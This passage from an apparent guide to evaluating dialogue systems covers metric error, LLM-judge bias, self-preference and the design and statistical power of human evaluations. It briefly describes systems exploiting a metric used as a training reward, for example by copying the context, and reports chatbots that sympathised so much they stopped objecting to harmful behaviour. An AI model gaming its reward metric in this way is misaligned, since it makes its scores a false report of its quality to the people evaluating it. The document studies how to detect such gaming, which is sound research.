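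Deriu and colleagues turned such counts into simple tests. They flagged a fixed reply if the same response made up more than 70% of the output, and copying if the average BLEU score between reply and context was above 0.2. They treated very low word variety combined with some overlap with the context as a sign of a template. These tests identified the strategy in 13 of 18 cases but missed, for example, a system that kept reordering the same few tokens. A team tuning a normal system should react well before 70%, so comparing each version with human replies or with its predecessor is more useful than waiting for a fixed threshold.

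The remaining safeguard is a second metric that is not used for tuning. If the tuning metric keeps rising while the second one falls, the team should stop and ask people to compare the latest version with an earlier one. Gandhi and colleagues' log probability worked this way. The second metric should be of a different type, because similar metrics tend to share weaknesses. A second judge should preferably come from another provider, since some judges favour their own provider's models. The team must not choose versions by the second metric, because that would make it another tuning target.

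Two metrics can both rise without the system improving. If Deriu and colleagues had trained on USR and kept MAUDE for evaluation, a shift towards copying could have raised both. Copies of the context had an average MAUDE score of 0.90 on PersonaChat, compared with 0.84 for the original chatbot's replies. Counting the words shared with the context would have exposed the copying, and so would reading a few conversations.

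When a warning sign appears, the team can return to the last version of the model that people rated well, correct the metric, and continue from there. It should add the new bad replies to the validation set, with human ratings, so that the next study tests whether the metric gives them low scores. If the metric is used as a training reward, shorter training or a stronger penalty for departing from the original model should also limit how much the model can exploit it.

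## Why a higher metric score does not show a better system

A system can score higher than a rival on a metric that neither team tuned against and still be worse, because the metric's scores contain errors. Errors that favour one system can reverse the ranking, as an earlier example showed, and even errors that affect both systems equally make a real difference harder to detect.

### Random error shrinks a real difference

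von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems*, model a simple kind of metric that marks each reply as acceptable or unacceptable. A system's true quality, $\alpha$, is the share of its replies that are good. The metric accepts a good reply with probability $\rho$ and rejects a bad one with probability $\eta$, so the share of replies it accepts is

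$$m = \alpha\rho + (1-\alpha)(1-\eta) = \alpha(\rho+\eta-1) + (1-\eta)$$

The part $(1-\alpha)(1-\eta)$ comes from bad replies that the metric wrongly accepts. If $\rho$ and $\eta$ are the same for systems A and B, the constant $1-\eta$ cancels out when we subtract one score from the other:

$$m_A - m_B = (\alpha_A - \alpha_B)(\rho+\eta-1)$$

A metric that correctly classifies 70% of good replies and 70% of bad ones multiplies every difference by 0.4, so a true lead of 10 percentage points appears as 4. If both rates are 50%, the multiplier is zero and the scores contain no information about quality.

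Smaller differences take more data to detect. von Däniken and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 scored replies per system, the 70% metric can distinguish systems whose true quality differs by about 11 points, while a perfect metric can distinguish systems 4 points apart. Differences of these sizes would only just reach statistical significance if the results came out exactly as expected, so a team would miss them about half the time. A team would need about 2,450 replies from each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference with the 70% metric.

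The number of replies needed is proportional to $1/(\rho+\eta-1)^2$. In this model, one human rating is as informative as about six scores from the 70% metric, and many more from a weaker one. When the task was to recognise translations without any errors, von Däniken and colleagues estimated an accuracy of about 60% for BleuRT, a metric trained on human ratings, and 52% for BLEU. At 52%, a true lead of 10 points appears as 0.4 points and would need roughly 120,000 translations from each system to reach significance. In a test on three chatbots, adding 10,000 USR scores per chatbot to 100 human ratings barely changed how confidently the researchers could rank them.

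Still, with this kind of error, the better system has the higher expected score as long as $\rho+\eta$ is greater than 1 and the same for both systems. People have this situation in mind when they argue that a metric's errors average out over many replies.

### Error that depends on the system can reverse the order

A metric may accept a slightly larger share of one system's bad replies than of another's. In an invented example, 60% of system A's replies are good, compared with 55% of system B's. The metric accepts 80% of good replies from either system. It rejects 80% of A's bad replies but only 70% of B's, perhaps because B's mistakes are more fluent.

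$$m_A = 0.60 \times 0.8 + 0.40 \times 0.2 = 0.56$$

$$m_B = 0.55 \times 0.8 + 0.45 \times 0.3 = 0.575$$

B is 5 points worse than A but scores 1.5 points higher. The metric looks acceptable by the usual standards, since it scores 80% of A's replies and 75.5% of B's correctly. In the notation used earlier, its average error is −0.04 for A and +0.025 for B. The difference between these errors is larger than the difference in quality.

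The table shows what happens as the team scores more replies.

| Replies scored per system | Chance that B scores higher | Chance that B's lead is statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 62% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 57% |
| 50,000 | over 99.9% | over 99% |

With 200 replies, the team would probably call the result a tie. With 50,000, it would almost certainly report a significant win for the wrong system. Human raters who judged 200 replies from each system without error would put A ahead about 84% of the time, and about 99% of the time with 1,000 replies. A significance test on metric scores shows only that the same system would probably score higher on new replies, not that people would prefer it.

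A small difference in leniency can cause this reversal. If the metric rejects B's bad replies less often than A's by $\delta$, and everything else stays the same, A's expected lead on the metric is $0.03 - 0.45\delta$, which reaches zero when $\delta$ is about 0.067. So a difference of under 7 percentage points in how often the metric catches bad replies is enough to cancel a true lead of 5 points.

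Such differences occur in real data. The basic model of von Däniken and colleagues assumes that $\rho$ and $\eta$ are the same for every system, but they found that most trained metrics performed differently on different translation systems. They therefore estimated both rates for each system from human ratings of its own output, and advised against using another system's rates.

In their advice on using the USR metric, Mehri and Eskenazi were particularly concerned about dialogue systems that are too similar to the models inside the metric, such as the one that judges whether a reply belongs to its conversation. A dialogue system built on a similar model may choose the replies that this model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. Any lead the system had on USR would then partly reflect this similarity. Many dialogue systems and LLM judges now come from the same few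 companies, so this concern applies more widely than it did in 2020.

### Measuring which system the errors favour

von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2024), in *Favi-Score*, propose a measure of which system a metric's mistakes favour. It applies to pairwise comparisons in which people and the metric each choose A, choose B or call a tie. The margin is the number of comparisons A wins minus the number B wins, and the Favi-Score is

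$$\Phi = \frac{\text{metric's margin} - \text{human margin}}{\text{number of disagreements}}$$

A mistake that turns one system's win into a win for the other changes the margin by 2, and a mistake that involves a tie changes it by 1. The score therefore ranges from −2 to 2. It is positive if the mistakes favour A on balance and negative if they favour B.

In an example from the paper, people prefer A in 600 of 1,000 comparisons, prefer B in 300, and call 100 a tie. The metric's ratings match theirs in only 520 comparisons, or 52%. But some of its errors favor A and others favor B, so they mostly cancel out. A's margin drops only from 300 to 250, which gives a Favi-Score of about −0.10, and A still wins easily.

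Conversely, a metric that almost always agrees with people can pick the wrong winner. Suppose people prefer A in 510 comparisons and B in 490, and the metric differs from their judgments in only 20 comparisons, each time scoring B higher where people chose A. It is right 98% of the time, but it scores B higher in 510 comparisons and A higher in 490. Its Favi-Score is −2, the worst possible, because every error favors B.

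von Däniken and colleagues prove that a metric with a Favi-Score of zero always gives two systems the same order as the human raters do. This follows from the formula, because the two margins must then be equal. They also write that a metric with a low score tends to preserve the order regardless of its accuracy. That is only safe if the metric makes few mistakes or the human margin is large. A metric with a score of −0.10 and 480 mistakes shifts the margin by 50, which would reverse any pair where people preferred A by less than that. The size of the shift depends on both numbers, so researchers should report the two margins as well as the score.

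The team applied the measure to five chatbots and a set of human replies, using 50 human ratings for each pair and five automatic metrics, including GRADE, MAUDE and USL-H. All five metrics favoured some systems over others, as did every metric the team tested for summarisation and translation.

Random mistakes also produce a Favi-Score other than zero, so this finding is less damaging than it sounds. If people prefer A in 600 comparisons and B in 400, and a metric reverses 20% of those judgments at random, A loses 120 wins and B loses 80. The Favi-Score is −0.4 even though the metric treats the two systems identically and A still wins. With only 50 ratings per pair, chance adds further noise. Still, the pairs that metrics put in the wrong order tended to have larger Favi-Scores. A metric's accuracy on individual comparisons had almost no correlation with its Favi-Score (−0.01), so agreement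 rates would have been little help in detecting errors that favor one system.

A metric can also rank two systems correctly but exaggerate the gap between them. For one pair of translation systems, people preferred the first system's output 24.1% of the time and the second's 18.6%, and judged the rest equal. COMET-22, a widely used translation metric, scored the first higher 57.5% of the time and the second higher 42.2%. The first system led by 5.5 points with people and 15.3 with COMET-22, largely because the metric almost never gives two translations the same score. A significance test on COMET-22's scores would make the difference look much clearer than it was to people.

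### Changing the judge changes the ranking

Researchers without human ratings often check an LLM judge's result by repeating the comparison with a judge from another company. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) tested how useful this check is. They used 4,000 "battles" from Chatbot Arena, each decided by a user's vote for one of two anonymous systems' answers. The battles covered nine systems, and 33 pairs of these systems had enough votes to compare. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and methods in advance, and expected judges to disagree often with voters about single battles but to rank the systems much as voters did.

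Five models judged every battle: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each was given the two answers in both orders, and Han and Kim recorded a tie if its choice changed with the order. They then built a ranking from each judge's verdicts and compared it with the ranking from the votes. For the 23 pairs where the votes showed a statistically significant winner, they also counted how often each judge found a significant winner and how often it was the same winner as the votes.

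| Judge | Rank correlation with voters (Kendall's tau) | Clear pairs where it found a winner (of 23) | Correct winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 14 | 7 |
| Majority of all five | 0.78 | 21 | 20 |

As expected, agreement on single battles was low for every judge (kappas from 0.05 to 0.30). But the rankings depended heavily on the judge. Of the 36 possible pairs of the nine systems, Haiku and Flash-Lite each ordered 34 as voters did, while Luna ordered only 21, and guessing would get 18 on average. When Luna found a significant difference on the clear pairs, it was right no more often than chance. A researcher who used only Luna could not have detected this from its scores.

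More verdicts from the same judge didn't solve the problem. Of the 23 clear pairs, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably reproduced the voters' choice on 22 with 25 verdicts per pair. Luna failed to do so on 16, even with up to 100. A small set of human ratings would have helped more, because it could have shown which judge to use.

#### What a second judge added

Among the three cheaper models (Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite), a single judge's significant conclusions were right 80% of the time on average. Requiring two judges from different companies to agree raised this average to 90%.

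But the whole improvement came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. When Luna and one of the other two judges found the same winner, they were right on seven of eight pairs, but the other 15 clear pairs produced no conclusion. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs and were wrong about the same one, so comparing them caught no mistakes. Without human ratings, a researcher couldn't tell these two situations apart, because agreement looks the same in both.

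A second judge can help expose a bad one. If the two rank different systems first, at least one is wrong, and the team should not base a claim on either. Even if they agree, both may be wrong.

The three cheaper judges also tended to disagree with voters on the same battles. When all three picked a winner, they all disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time, compared with 3.5% if their disagreements had been independent. The judges may share a bias, but each battle has only one vote, and some voters presumably preferred answers that most people would have liked less. Han and Kim's data can't separate these explanations. The judges shared only one wrong conclusion across the 23 clear pairs, which suggests that unusual votes explain a good part of the shared disagreement.

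#### Biases behind the rankings

The judges' errors varied with the company that made each system. Luna scored Anthropic's systems 0.245 higher than voters did, on a scale where a loss counts as 0 and a win as 1. Voters put the three Anthropic systems in the last three places, so this bias probably explains much of why Luna ranked the systems poorly. Luna didn't favour OpenAI, its own maker.

Flash-Lite had a strong bias too. It scored Google's systems 0.155 higher than voters did, and OpenAI's 0.125 higher. Its ranking was still one of the two best, because voters also put Google's and OpenAI's systems in the top four places, so the bias mostly exaggerated real differences. Haiku's biases were in similar directions, which may also help to explain why these two judges needed so few verdicts. A judge that ranks one group of systems almost perfectly can still be unreliable for another. If Google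 released a weak system, for example, Flash-Lite's bias could hide the weakness.

Larger models did not agree better with voters. Opus and Sonnet ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while voters ranked it seventh. The models' ranking may have been right in some sense, for instance if it depended more on correctness and the voters' ranking depended more on presentation. The study can't settle this because it used user preference as its standard. That standard is necessary to show that users prefer a system, but showing that its answers are more accurate requires a different one.

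The study has other limits. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, so its results may reflect that setting more than the model, and the benefit of a second judge depends entirely on Luna. Han and Kim had planned to include a sixth judge but dropped it for practical reasons after seeing some results. The most important limit for dialogue research is that every battle consists of one request and two answers, so faults that appear only over several turns, like the excessive questions from Hugging Face's chatbot in ConvAI2, could not affect the votes or the verdicts. Longer conversations give systems more ways to differ, so there is little reason to expect judges to rank the systems more consistently, but this would need testing.

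#### Judges and their own answers

*Self-Preference of AI Judges*, by the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, reports a related bias in LLM judges, which prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do (Arena, 2026). According to Han and Kim's summary, twelve models judged 1,460 English battles from 2026. Most favoured their own answers and those of related models, and the judges agreed with one another far more often than with the voter. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. As in Han and Kim's own study, one voter's choice is a noisy standard, so the judges weren't necessarily wrong in the other 39.4% of cases. Still, even a unanimous panel of models is a poor predictor of what a particular user will prefer.

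The size of self-preference is disputed. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured it across 20 models and found that more capable models often showed no less of it, and sometimes more. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) argues that many earlier tests overstated it. A model that can't solve a problem is also likely to misjudge answers to it, so it may choose its own wrong answer when it would have chosen another model's wrong answer just as readily. When the paper compared the judges with a baseline that allows for this, only 51% of the initial findings of self-preference remained statistically significant.

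The reason for a judge's bias matters for fixing the judge, but less for deciding whether its ranking can support a claim. Whatever the reason, a judge that chooses its own system's wrong answers too often will score that system too high. Using a judge unrelated to either system avoids the most obvious form of this problem, but it wouldn't have been enough in Han and Kim's study, where Luna's largest bias was towards another company's systems.

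### High agreement can go with more false findings

Researchers commonly report a judge's agreement with human raters and then run significance tests on its raw scores. Arawjo simulated judges with different amounts of bias and random error, and found that the risk of a false finding from these tests can be highest when agreement is high. For scores on a 1-to-5 scale, the risk peaked at agreement levels of about 0.80 to 0.90 on common measures such as weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. It returned to the intended 5% only when agreement was above 0.99.

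Random error makes bias harder to detect, just as it does real differences, so a judge whose scores correlate better with true quality can produce more false findings. Suppose two systems are equally good, their quality scores have a standard deviation of 1, and a judge rates one system 0.2 points too high relative to the other. A team scores 200 replies from each. If the judge also adds random error with a standard deviation of 2, its scores correlate with the true ones at about 0.45, and a standard test finds a significant difference 15% of the time. If the random error has a standard deviation of only 0.5, the correlation rises to 0.89, but false findings rise to 43%. The bias is the same in both cases, but the test detects it more often when there is less random error.

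This is not a reason to choose a worse judge, since in practice a judge that agrees better with people may well have less bias too. Exactly where the peak falls also depends on the range of judges Arawjo simulated. For yes-or-no judgments, higher agreement did reduce the risk of false findings. But a judge with a kappa of 0.81, which many papers would call almost perfect, still produced false findings about 37% of the time in one set of simulations with a strong bias. Agreement figures combine random error and bias, while false findings depend mainly on how the bias differs between the groups being compared.

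Arawjo also gives an example with real scores, in which an imaginary researcher wants to know whether the quality of students' writing differs between four topics. Six language models from six providers score each of 860 essays by students learning English in the United States, and the researcher averages their scores. To check these scores, the researcher compares them with those of two trained raters on 30 randomly chosen essays per topic. The models' scores agree with the raters' at a weighted kappa of 0.66, which counts as "substantial" on a widely used scale.

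The researcher then tests the judges' scores for all 860 essays and finds a significant difference between topics (p = 0.00019). Three of the six pairs of topics also differ significantly. But trained raters had scored every essay too, and their scores show no significant difference between topics (p = 0.47). Their averages for the four topics range from 3.06 to 3.15 on the 5-point scale. On average, the judges had scored essays on "Being busy" 0.15 points too high and those on "Distance learning" 0.06 points too low. A correction based on the 120 human-rated essays removed the false finding.

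The groups here are essay topics, not dialogue systems, but the same statistics apply. The researcher had followed most of the usual advice, including random sampling, two raters, several judges and separate examples for tuning the judges. Averaging six judges reduced their individual errors but did not remove the error they shared. The bias was small, but dialogue systems often differ by only 0.1 or 0.2 points on a 5-point scale, and a bias of this size can account for the whole difference.

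### When metric rankings do hold

Some metrics nevertheless rank systems very well. Arena introduced AutoEval in July 2026 to give new models a provisional score before enough people have voted on them. It is a reward model, a model trained to predict human preferences, and was trained on millions of votes from the site. To test it, Arena trained a version on votes up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score more than 40 models released later. The rank correlation with the eventual human scores was above 0.98. When two models' human scores differed by more than 10 points, AutoEval ranked them in the same order as the human scores over 90% of the time, and when they differed by more than 15 points, it always did.

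These gaps are small. On Arena's scale, a 10-point lead means winning only about 51.4% of votes. AutoEval also worked on models it hadn't seen, which earlier sections described as the hardest condition for a judge to meet. This is probably the best evidence so far that a metric can replace a human comparison in some settings.

However, the conditions were unusually favourable to AutoEval. It learned from the site whose votes it predicts, and most teams don't have millions of ratings from their own users. Arena reports that AutoEval predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than leading LLM judges, so its results don't carry over to a judge that a team sets up with a prompt. The developers of the tested models also could not tune them to AutoEval scores, because Arena had not yet launched it. Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist models before a full human evaluation, and replaces its provisional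 scores once enough people have voted.

Other high correlations are weaker evidence about close comparisons. In *Decentralized Arena*, Yin, Zhou and colleagues ranked 66 language models by having models judge one another, and the rankings had a correlation of up to 0.97 with human judgments. A group that large contains many pairs that are easy to order. If a metric swapped first place with second, third with fourth and so on down the list, it would get 33 neighbouring pairs wrong, but its Spearman correlation with the correct ranking would still be 0.999. That metric would work well for sorting models into strong, middling and weak, but it could not be used to decide which of the two best models is better.

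JuStRank, a 2025 study by Gera and colleagues, tested how well LLM judges rank systems. As Han and Kim describe it, the study compared the rankings from 48 judges with a leaderboard based on human votes, counting each combination of a model and a scoring method as a separate judge. It found that judges that do well on individual answers don't necessarily rank systems well, or vice versa. A team that wants to rank systems should therefore choose a judge that has ranked systems well before, ideally systems similar to those the team plans to compare.

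Studies of summarisation and translation show that metrics are less reliable when the difference between systems is small. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) pointed out that researchers validate metrics on systems of widely varying quality but then use them to support claims of small improvements. For pairs of summarisation systems whose scores differed by the small amounts common in practice, they estimated that ROUGE's correlation with human judgments was close to zero. Kocmi and colleagues (2021) studied thousands of translation systems and found that metrics were more accurate on pairs that people could clearly distinguish. They also found that the best learned metrics did better than BLEU, and concluded that relying on BLEU alone had led to bad decisions about which systems to release.

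In 2024, Kocmi and colleagues studied how large a difference in each metric has to be before people are likely to agree that the higher-scoring system is better. They found the size of the difference more dependable than p-values, because a p-value keeps shrinking as the test set grows, even when the lead stays the same. Dialogue researchers could build a table of agreement rates for an LLM judge from past comparisons in which people had rated both systems. They might find, for example, that people had agreed with a lead of 0.3 points in nine cases out of ten, but with a lead of 0.05 in only about half. The table would need updating as systems change, and a team with an unusual new system couldn't rely on it.

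Human evaluation also has difficulty ranking systems that are nearly equal. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, 2026) showed that removing 0.003% of the human votes on Chatbot Arena could change which model ranks first. Rankings based on LLM judges were, in general, neither more nor less fragile than those based on human votes. The rankings from MT-bench, a smaller set of questions, were more robust, probably because the questions were carefully written and the raters were experts. When two systems are nearly equal, a metric can easily rank them wrongly, but a casual human vote may not be more reliable.

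## Running the human evaluation behind a claim

Human raters, like automatic metrics, can rank two close systems wrongly, so a human evaluation supports a claim only if it had a good chance of detecting the difference. Researchers have to decide whether raters talk to the systems or read logged conversations, whether they judge single replies or whole dialogues, what form their judgments take, and who the raters are. Several of these choices should depend on the claim. If a team wants to say that users enjoy its chatbot more than a rival's, it needs raters who have talked to the chatbots. Raters who only read transcripts are enough if the claim is that the team's chatbot contradicts itself less often.

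### Talking to a system or reading its conversations

In a live evaluation, the rater chats with the system and then judges it. This comes closest to ordinary use, but it is slow, and careless raters can make the results unusable. ConvAI2, the chatbot competition described earlier, had an open live evaluation as well as the paid one. Many of the open evaluation's conversations were senseless or offensive, and the organisers discarded its results.

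*Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Ji, Graham and colleagues, 2022) showed that paid crowd workers can give usable live ratings if researchers filter them. Each worker held six conversations on topics of their own choice, five with ordinary chatbots and one with a decoy that sent random, garbled lines from old dialogues. The workers didn't know which system was which. After each conversation, they used a slider to rate how strongly they agreed or disagreed with seven statements, including that the chatbot was interesting. Ji and colleagues then dropped every worker who hadn't scored the decoy significantly below the other chatbots, which removed 30% of the workers in the first run and 44% in the second. They also rescaled each remaining worker's scores using that worker's average and spread, so that harsh and lenient raters counted equally.

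The two runs covered the same ten chatbots, and their overall scores correlated at 0.969 between runs. Like any system-level correlation, this partly reflects how much the chatbots differed. A claim of superiority compares two systems, and the runs led to the same conclusion at the 5% level for 82% of pairs. Ten chatbots form 45 pairs, so the conclusions differed for about eight, presumably because a difference was significant in one run and not in the other.

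The alternative is to have one group of people talk to the systems and another group read the logs. In *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019), the reader sees two whole conversations side by side, one from each system, and answers a question such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" A team can compare a new system with stored conversations from an older one, as Li and colleagues did with the ConvAI2 logs. The risk is that the people who talked to the older system may have been chattier or more patient. Readers may also pay less attention than participants do. *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (2023) uses ratings from students who had chatted with four chatbots and from crowd workers who had only read the dialogues, and suggests that people find chatting much more compelling than reading.

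Researchers can save more time by having each system talk to itself instead of to people, as Roller and colleagues did for their intermediate comparisons. When Li and colleagues tried such "self-chats", most systems ranked in the same order as in conversations with people, but Hugging Face's ConvAI2 entry did much worse. Readers preferred it to the competition's baseline in 55% of comparisons when both had talked to people, but in only 26% when each had talked to itself.

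In *Spot The Bot*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2020) had different chatbots talk to each other, mixed these conversations with ones between people, and asked readers whether each speaker was a human or a bot. A chatbot wins if the reader finds it more human than its partner. The baseline again beat Hugging Face's system, winning 77% of the decided cases, although ConvAI2's raters had scored Hugging Face higher after live conversations. So two methods that left people out of the conversations reversed the ranking people gave after talking to the systems. Li and colleagues recommend self-chats for early experiments, but such conversations are a poor basis for a claim about how well a system converses with people.

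The time saved may also be smaller than it seems. Deriu and colleagues estimate that comparing five systems takes 160 minutes of rating with their method, Spot the Bot, and 20,000 minutes with live conversations. Both figures look wrong. ConvAI2 used 100 conversations per system at about four minutes each, or 2,000 minutes for five systems. The Spot the Bot figure assumes about 40 conversations per pair of systems, the number needed for a stable ranking, and one 24-second label per conversation. But two readers labelled each conversation at three different lengths, which makes six labels. If the stable ranking depended on all six, the ten pairs would take 960 minutes, and the method would save about half the time instead of 99%.

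### Replies or dialogues, scores or choices

Raters can judge each reply as it appears or the whole dialogue at the end, and they can score one system or choose between two. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared five methods combining these options. The researchers tested a version of Blenderbot that they expected to win against three others: the same model without its minimum reply length, a model with a thirtieth of the parameters, and a model trained on Reddit without further training on conversations. Each conversation had six messages from each side. In one method, the worker saw a reply from both systems after every message and picked the better one, which became the next line of the conversation.

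The table shows how often the expected winner won when people were asked which system they would prefer or how engaging they found each one.

| Method | Against shorter replies | Against smaller model | Against Reddit-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two replies at every turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Choice between two dialogues with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Choice between two self-chats | 82% | 55% | 66% |
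| Yes-or-no mark for every reply | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Score from 1 to 5 for the dialogue | 58% | 60% | 71% |

No method was best for all three comparisons. Smith and colleagues suggest that readers notice a difference in length most easily when they see two dialogues side by side, while people having a conversation notice at once when a reply makes no sense. The smaller model was hard to distinguish from the larger one with any method.

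The percentages aren't fully comparable, because the two methods that collect a judgment at every turn score each conversation by which model won more of the later replies, and this exaggerates a lead. If we instead count all the choices between replies, the first row becomes 63%, 48% and 80%. Choosing at every turn is then clearly worse than comparing dialogues at detecting a difference in length, but still the best at detecting the lack of conversational training.

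A larger percentage isn't always more accurate. People favored the longer replies 77–82% of the time when they compared dialogues, but only 58% of the time when they scored each system separately. Users normally talk to one system at a time, so the smaller figure may be fairer for a claim about their experience.

Other comparisons of scores and choices are just as mixed. On one set of conversations, Li and colleagues found significant differences in engagingness for eight of ten pairs of systems when readers chose between dialogues, and for six when raters gave scores. On PersonaChat, choices between conversations with people separated only three of nine pairs, while scores separated five. Choices between self-chats separated all nine, but Hugging Face's system came last in those self-chats. Practical reasons may therefore decide which method to use. Choices suit a claim about two systems,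 because raters don't have to agree on what "4 out of 5" means. With ten systems, there are 45 pairs to compare, so scoring each system is cheaper.

Scores for whole dialogues depend heavily on the ending. Smith and colleagues found that workers' ratings of the last replies predicted their final score better than their ratings of the first replies did. The first replies are mostly greetings, so they give raters little to judge. The smaller Blenderbot did very well on the first turn, apparently because it said "Hi" more often.

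The wording of the question may matter too. Li and colleagues tried 13 wordings on a pair of conversations where the better speaker should have been obvious. Raters agreed 87% of the time when they had to call one speaker interesting and the other boring, but only 70% of the time when they were asked which was more boring. Each wording had only about 20 answers, so chance could explain a gap of this size. Still, a small trial run like this can expose a confusing question.

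All these comparisons used chatbots from 2022 or earlier, and the faults of current ones may take longer to appear. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users who grew more hostile and evasive about a moral problem as the conversation went on. The chatbots mostly stayed safe and polite, but their failures became more likely as the simulated users grew more emotional. For instance, they gave repetitive or moralising replies, or sympathised so much that they stopped objecting to harmful behaviour. An LLM judge scored these conversations, with only a small human check, so the results don't show how real users would react. But they suggest that testing a claim about sensitive conversations requires more than six messages from each side.

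### Marking specific behaviours

Researchers can have people mark every reply in which a chatbot contradicts itself, instead of asking them how consistent it is. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) tested this approach, which they call ABC-Eval, in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*. Students held 400 conversations of about 30 turns with four chatbots. Trained crowd workers marked up to 16 behaviours in these conversations, such as ignoring the user, repeating earlier information or getting a fact wrong. Other workers scored the same conversations or chose between them. Finch and colleagues counted how many of the six pairs of chatbots each method could separate at the 5% significance level with 32 conversations per chatbot.

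| Method | Median minutes per dialogue | Pairs separated on consistency | Pairs separated on overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the dialogue | 2.8 | 2 | 1 |
| Choice between two dialogues | 4.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Score for every reply | 19.9 | 2 | 4 |
| Marked behaviours | 15.2 | 5 (self-contradiction) | not measured |

Self-contradiction was the most sensitive of the consistency marks. Repetition separated three pairs, and contradicting the user separated one. The tests for marked behaviours appear to treat every reply as an independent observation. Replies in the same conversation tend to resemble each other, so this would make the method look more sensitive than it is.

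Finch and colleagues recommend scoring whole dialogues as the cheapest way to measure overall quality, and marking behaviours to find a system's strengths and weaknesses. But the 19.9 minutes for scoring every reply cover eight qualities, which workers rated separately. A team that needs only overall quality might spend about 2.5 minutes per dialogue scoring every reply, so this method could be better value than the recommendation implies.

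Marking specific behaviours lets a team make precise claims. "Contradicts itself in 2% of replies, compared with 5%" is more informative than a lead of 0.3 in consistency. But such a claim doesn't establish that the system is better overall. In the same study, common-sense errors were among the strongest predictors of how highly the students rated a conversation, while the use of factual knowledge was a poor predictor. A team that tests all 16 behaviours could also find a false difference by chance. If two systems behave identically and the tests are independent, there is a 56% chance that at least one test will be significant at the 5% level. The team should therefore name the behaviour its claim depends on before marking starts.

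### Choosing the raters for a claim

According to Mehri and colleagues, trained experts usually agree with one another more than crowd workers do, and detect smaller differences. But experts are harder to recruit, which makes the evaluation harder for others to repeat. As the summaries example showed, an expert panel and a crowd panel can disagree almost completely, so a team can't simply substitute one for the other.

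Two groups of raters sometimes rank systems in a similar order even when one group gives lower scores. In an early Alexa Prize competition for voice chatbots, Amazon employees' ratings were on average 20% lower than the general public's, but the two groups' overall scores correlated at 0.93. Ji and colleagues point out that the organisers didn't report how many judgments this correlation was based on.

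Experts and crowd workers may not be the people who will use the system. Smith and colleagues suggest that conversations are more natural when people want to talk to a chatbot without being paid, and that researchers can then measure how long users stay and whether they return. But a company's users may want something different from what the researchers are studying, and other groups can't easily repeat an experiment on a private service. A high return rate can also mean that users didn't get what they needed the first time.

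The choice of evaluators also depends on the claim. Doctors should judge whether medical advice is correct, but patients should judge whether they find it clear. A paper that claims both needs both groups.

### How many judgments a claim needs

Suppose people compare two systems and must choose one. If the true preference for the better system is $p$, the number of independent judgments needed for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level is about

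$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of success, called power.

| True preference for the better system | Judgments needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | about 195 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |

Halving the lead to be detected roughly quadruples the sample size needed, and the same holds for differences in scores. Finch and colleagues calculate that 100 dialogues per chatbot give 80% power to detect a difference of 0.4 on a 5-point scale, if scores have a standard deviation of 1. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 1,570 dialogues per chatbot.

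These numbers assume independent judgments, which are hard to get. Someone who dislikes being asked questions will vote against an inquisitive chatbot every time, so that person's tenth vote adds less information than a first vote from someone new. If each person gives $m$ judgments, and two judgments by the same person correlate at $r$, the team has to multiply the required number by

$$1 + (m-1)\,r$$

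If each person gives ten judgments and the correlation between the same person's judgments is only 0.1, the study needs 1.9 times as many judgments. Detecting a 60% preference then takes about 370 judgments from 37 people, instead of 195 judgments.

Repeated ratings of one dialogue cause the same problem, and the correlation is usually higher because everyone is reading the same text. If ten people each rate the same 50 dialogues from a system, and ratings of the same dialogue correlate at 0.5, the factor is 5.5. The 500 ratings are then worth about 91 independent ones. More raters would make each dialogue's score more reliable, but the team would still know how the system behaved in only 50 conversations. In their first run, Ji and colleagues report 707 to 798 ratings per chatbot, but every conversation received seven ratings, so these come from only 101 to 114 conversations.

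When one person rates several dialogues, or several people rate the same dialogue, a team can account for the repetition with a mixed-effects model, which estimates separately how much ratings vary between people, between dialogues and between systems. A simpler option is to collect many dialogues and ask each person for only a few judgments.

Two nearly equal systems can determine how many conversations a larger study needs. In Spot the Bot, two of the six PersonaChat systems were almost tied, and Deriu and colleagues needed at least 40 conversations per pair of systems to keep the whole ranking stable. When they removed either of the two, 25 per pair were enough. Reporting the two as tied would have taken fewer conversations than trying to separate them.

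### Safeguards

Most of the following precautions cost little compared with the ratings themselves.

1. Before collecting any ratings, write down the main question, the number of judgments, the statistical test and the rules for dropping raters. Otherwise, a team can keep collecting until the result is significant, or drop raters until it is.
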